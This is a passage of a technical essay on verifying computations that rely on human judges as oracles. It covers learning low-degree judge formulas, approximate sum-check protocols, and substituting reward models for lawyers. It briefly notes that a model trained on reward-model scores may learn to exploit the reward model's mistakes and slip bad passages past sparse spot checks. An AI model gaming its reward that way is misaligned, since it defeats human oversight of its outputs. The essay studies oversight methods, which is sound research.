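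Majority votes can help when the verdict is yes or no. If each lawyer is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and 21 lawyers answer each question, the majority answers are correct for the whole list with probability above 99%. This takes 95,046 answers, about as much work as reviewing 24 contracts.

### Letting the prover learn the judge

A prover can take over most of this work. The protocol below is a short calculation and not one of Chen and colleagues' theorems:

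1. The prover sends the 4,526 coefficients of a formula that it claims describes the judge.
2. The verifier picks 35 of the 2³⁰ combinations of features at random and asks the judge about each.
3. The verifier accepts the formula if it predicts all 35 answers.

A nonzero multilinear polynomial of degree k is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−k) of the Boolean points. Two different formulas of degree 3 therefore disagree on at least one eighth of all combinations of features, so a false formula passes a test of 35 random questions with probability at most (7/8)³⁵, or about 0.9%. The questions use only ordinary yes-or-no features, and the test does not have to be repeated for later contracts.

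This test can also tolerate occasional mistakes. If the judge errs at random on 1% of questions, the verifier can ask 150 questions and allow up to seven mismatches. It then rejects a correct formula, or accepts a false one, with probability below 1%.

The difficulty is the assumption that the degree is exactly 3, which is very restrictive for a judge who only says yes or no. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved in the 1990s that a yes-or-no function of degree k depends on at most k · 2^(k−1) variables. For k = 3 that is 12, so the judge would have to ignore at least 18 of the 30 features. A lawyer who approves a passage only if it meets all 30 requirements follows a rule of degree 30. Two rules of degree 30 may disagree on only one combination of features, which random questions would almost never find. A numerical score can have degree 3 and still depend on every feature, but people would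 have to give such scores consistently.

Someone must also decide which features each real passage has. If this takes a lawyer, the computation still contains oracle gates. Some combinations of features may describe no possible passage, so the lawyer could not answer questions about them.

### Which oracles can be learned?

In slides on their impossibility theorem, Barbara and colleagues likewise recommend learning any oracle that is easy to learn or predict, then using an ordinary short argument. A random oracle is at the other extreme because nobody can predict its answers. Random low-degree polynomials lie in between because they can contain too much information to learn but still have useful structure. Barbara and colleagues leave open exactly which property of an oracle rules out short arguments.

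Chen and colleagues ask the related question of whether single-prover protocols could work for a broader class of "learnable" oracles. The test with 35 questions suggests that it would be enough if any two judges in the class disagreed on a large share of the questions people can answer. The prover has to learn the judge, but the verifier only has to recognise a wrong formula, which is easy under this condition.

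Neural networks as a class do not meet this condition, because two different networks can agree on all but a few inputs. The verifier could learn from random questions only that the prover's model of the judge is right about most questions. That could be enough for a computation that tolerates a few wrong answers, but a single wrong answer can change the verdict on the contract.

### Close to a polynomial, but not equal to one

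Human judgment is more likely to be close to a low-degree polynomial than to equal one. In *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) proved that some circuits with a fixed number of layers d, built from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, have such approximations over the real numbers.

They write the two truth values as 1 and −1 and expand the circuit's output as a weighted sum of products of its inputs. If the circuit has M gates, the squared weights of all products with more than t inputs add up to at most

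2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

Dropping these products leaves a polynomial of degree at most t, and the bound limits its average squared error. A program can estimate the remaining weights from random examples and use the polynomial's sign to predict the output on most other random inputs. The guarantee is useful mainly for very large circuits. For a circuit with two layers and 1,000 gates, the bound falls to 1% only when t reaches about 124,000.

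Being right on most random inputs may not be enough. If a lawyer approves a passage only when it meets all 30 requirements, the constant answer "no" is correct for all but one of the 2³⁰ combinations of met and unmet requirements. Its average error is tiny, but it is wrong on the only combination the lawyer would approve.

Over a finite field, an approximation that is right about nearly every real question can still be wrong at nearly every point where the verifier might query it. The extension of the lawyer's rule is x₁x₂…x₃₀, and the extension of "always say no" is 0. Modulo p = 2⁶¹ − 1, these polynomials agree on at most a fraction 30/p of the field points.

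The Schwartz–Zippel lemma does not justify running the protocols over the real numbers with a verifier that tests whether two values are close, because it only limits how often two different polynomials are exactly equal. For example, x¹⁰ and the zero polynomial are equal only at x = 0, and they differ by 1 at x = 1, but at a random point between 0 and 1 they differ by less than 0.001 about half the time.

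Approximate checks also let a cheating prover reduce its error gradually. Suppose its claimed total in sum-check is too high by 1. In the first round, it adds X to the true polynomial. This passes the round's check because X equals 0 and 1 at the two Boolean points, and those values add up to the excess. If the challenge r is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the next claim is too high by only r. After 20 such rounds, the error is typically a few billionths. In a finite field, the prover gains nothing from a smaller error, because the verifier rejects any difference at the final check.

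*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, replaces the count of roots with limits on how often a low-degree polynomial can be small. Its verifier works with rounded numbers and still catches large errors. But over the real numbers, an error may have to exceed the rounding error by a factor exponential in the number of variables times the degree before the verifier is guaranteed to catch it at least half the time. More variables or a higher degree therefore require more digits of precision.

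*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to layered circuits. GKR merges two claims by moving to a random point on a line, but that point may fall outside the region where the error bounds hold. The paper instead combines the claims with a random weight and keeps every coordinate on the unit circle, the set of complex numbers at distance 1 from zero.

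These results are promising for scientific computing and neural networks, where the parties have an explicit polynomial or circuit. They are less useful when the oracle is a human judge, because they replace field elements with real or complex numbers. A lawyer, for example, cannot say whether a passage is acceptable when one of its features has the value i, the square root of −1.

### Putting a model in the person's place

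Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer. Replacing the lawyer with such a model R makes the computation checkable. R is a neural network, so its owner can prove that C^R(x) = 1 with a proof of inference, whatever R's degree. The verifier then needs no human answers, but the proof is about R's judgments. The soundness error does not account for cases where the lawyers would judge differently.

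*DualEval* (2026) measures this difference for two reward models, one proprietary and one public. The test used 891 pairs of answers for which a person had picked a clear winner, and counted how often each model picked the same answer, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
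| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Some of these misses probably reflect disagreement between people, since even experts often pick different winners. The figures also come from comparing answers, and a specialised model might do better at approving contract passages. But even a model that matched the lawyers on 99.9% of passages would misjudge about four of the 4,000, and one wrong approval could be enough to pass a bad contract.

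Accuracy on a fixed test may also overstate how well a reward model works in training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites research showing that a reward model's high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee that models trained with it will behave well. Combining several reward models helps, but leaves some errors that training can exploit. A model rewarded for high scores from R may therefore learn to write the passages that R misjudges.

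The verifier can look for such mistakes by having lawyers review a random sample of the contract's passages. But these spot checks will probably miss a single bad passage, just as they did without R.

### Tasks without a known procedure

The verifier also needs a description of the procedure C, a limit that Chen and colleagues state and that would remain even if the judge's formula were known perfectly. For some tasks, nobody can write that description. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for a field of research that no person understands. People might be able to judge individual sentences of the plan without knowing which combination of those judgments would show that it is safe. A prover could then prove that the plan passes a particular checklist, but not that the checklist covers everything that matters.

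One can always define C as a single oracle gate for the question "Is this plan safe?" The verifier then needs only one query, but answering it is the whole task. The protocol saves people no work if they can answer the question, and its answers are unreliable when they cannot, even if the oracle is low-degree. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could work when people cannot perform the task they are training the AI to do.
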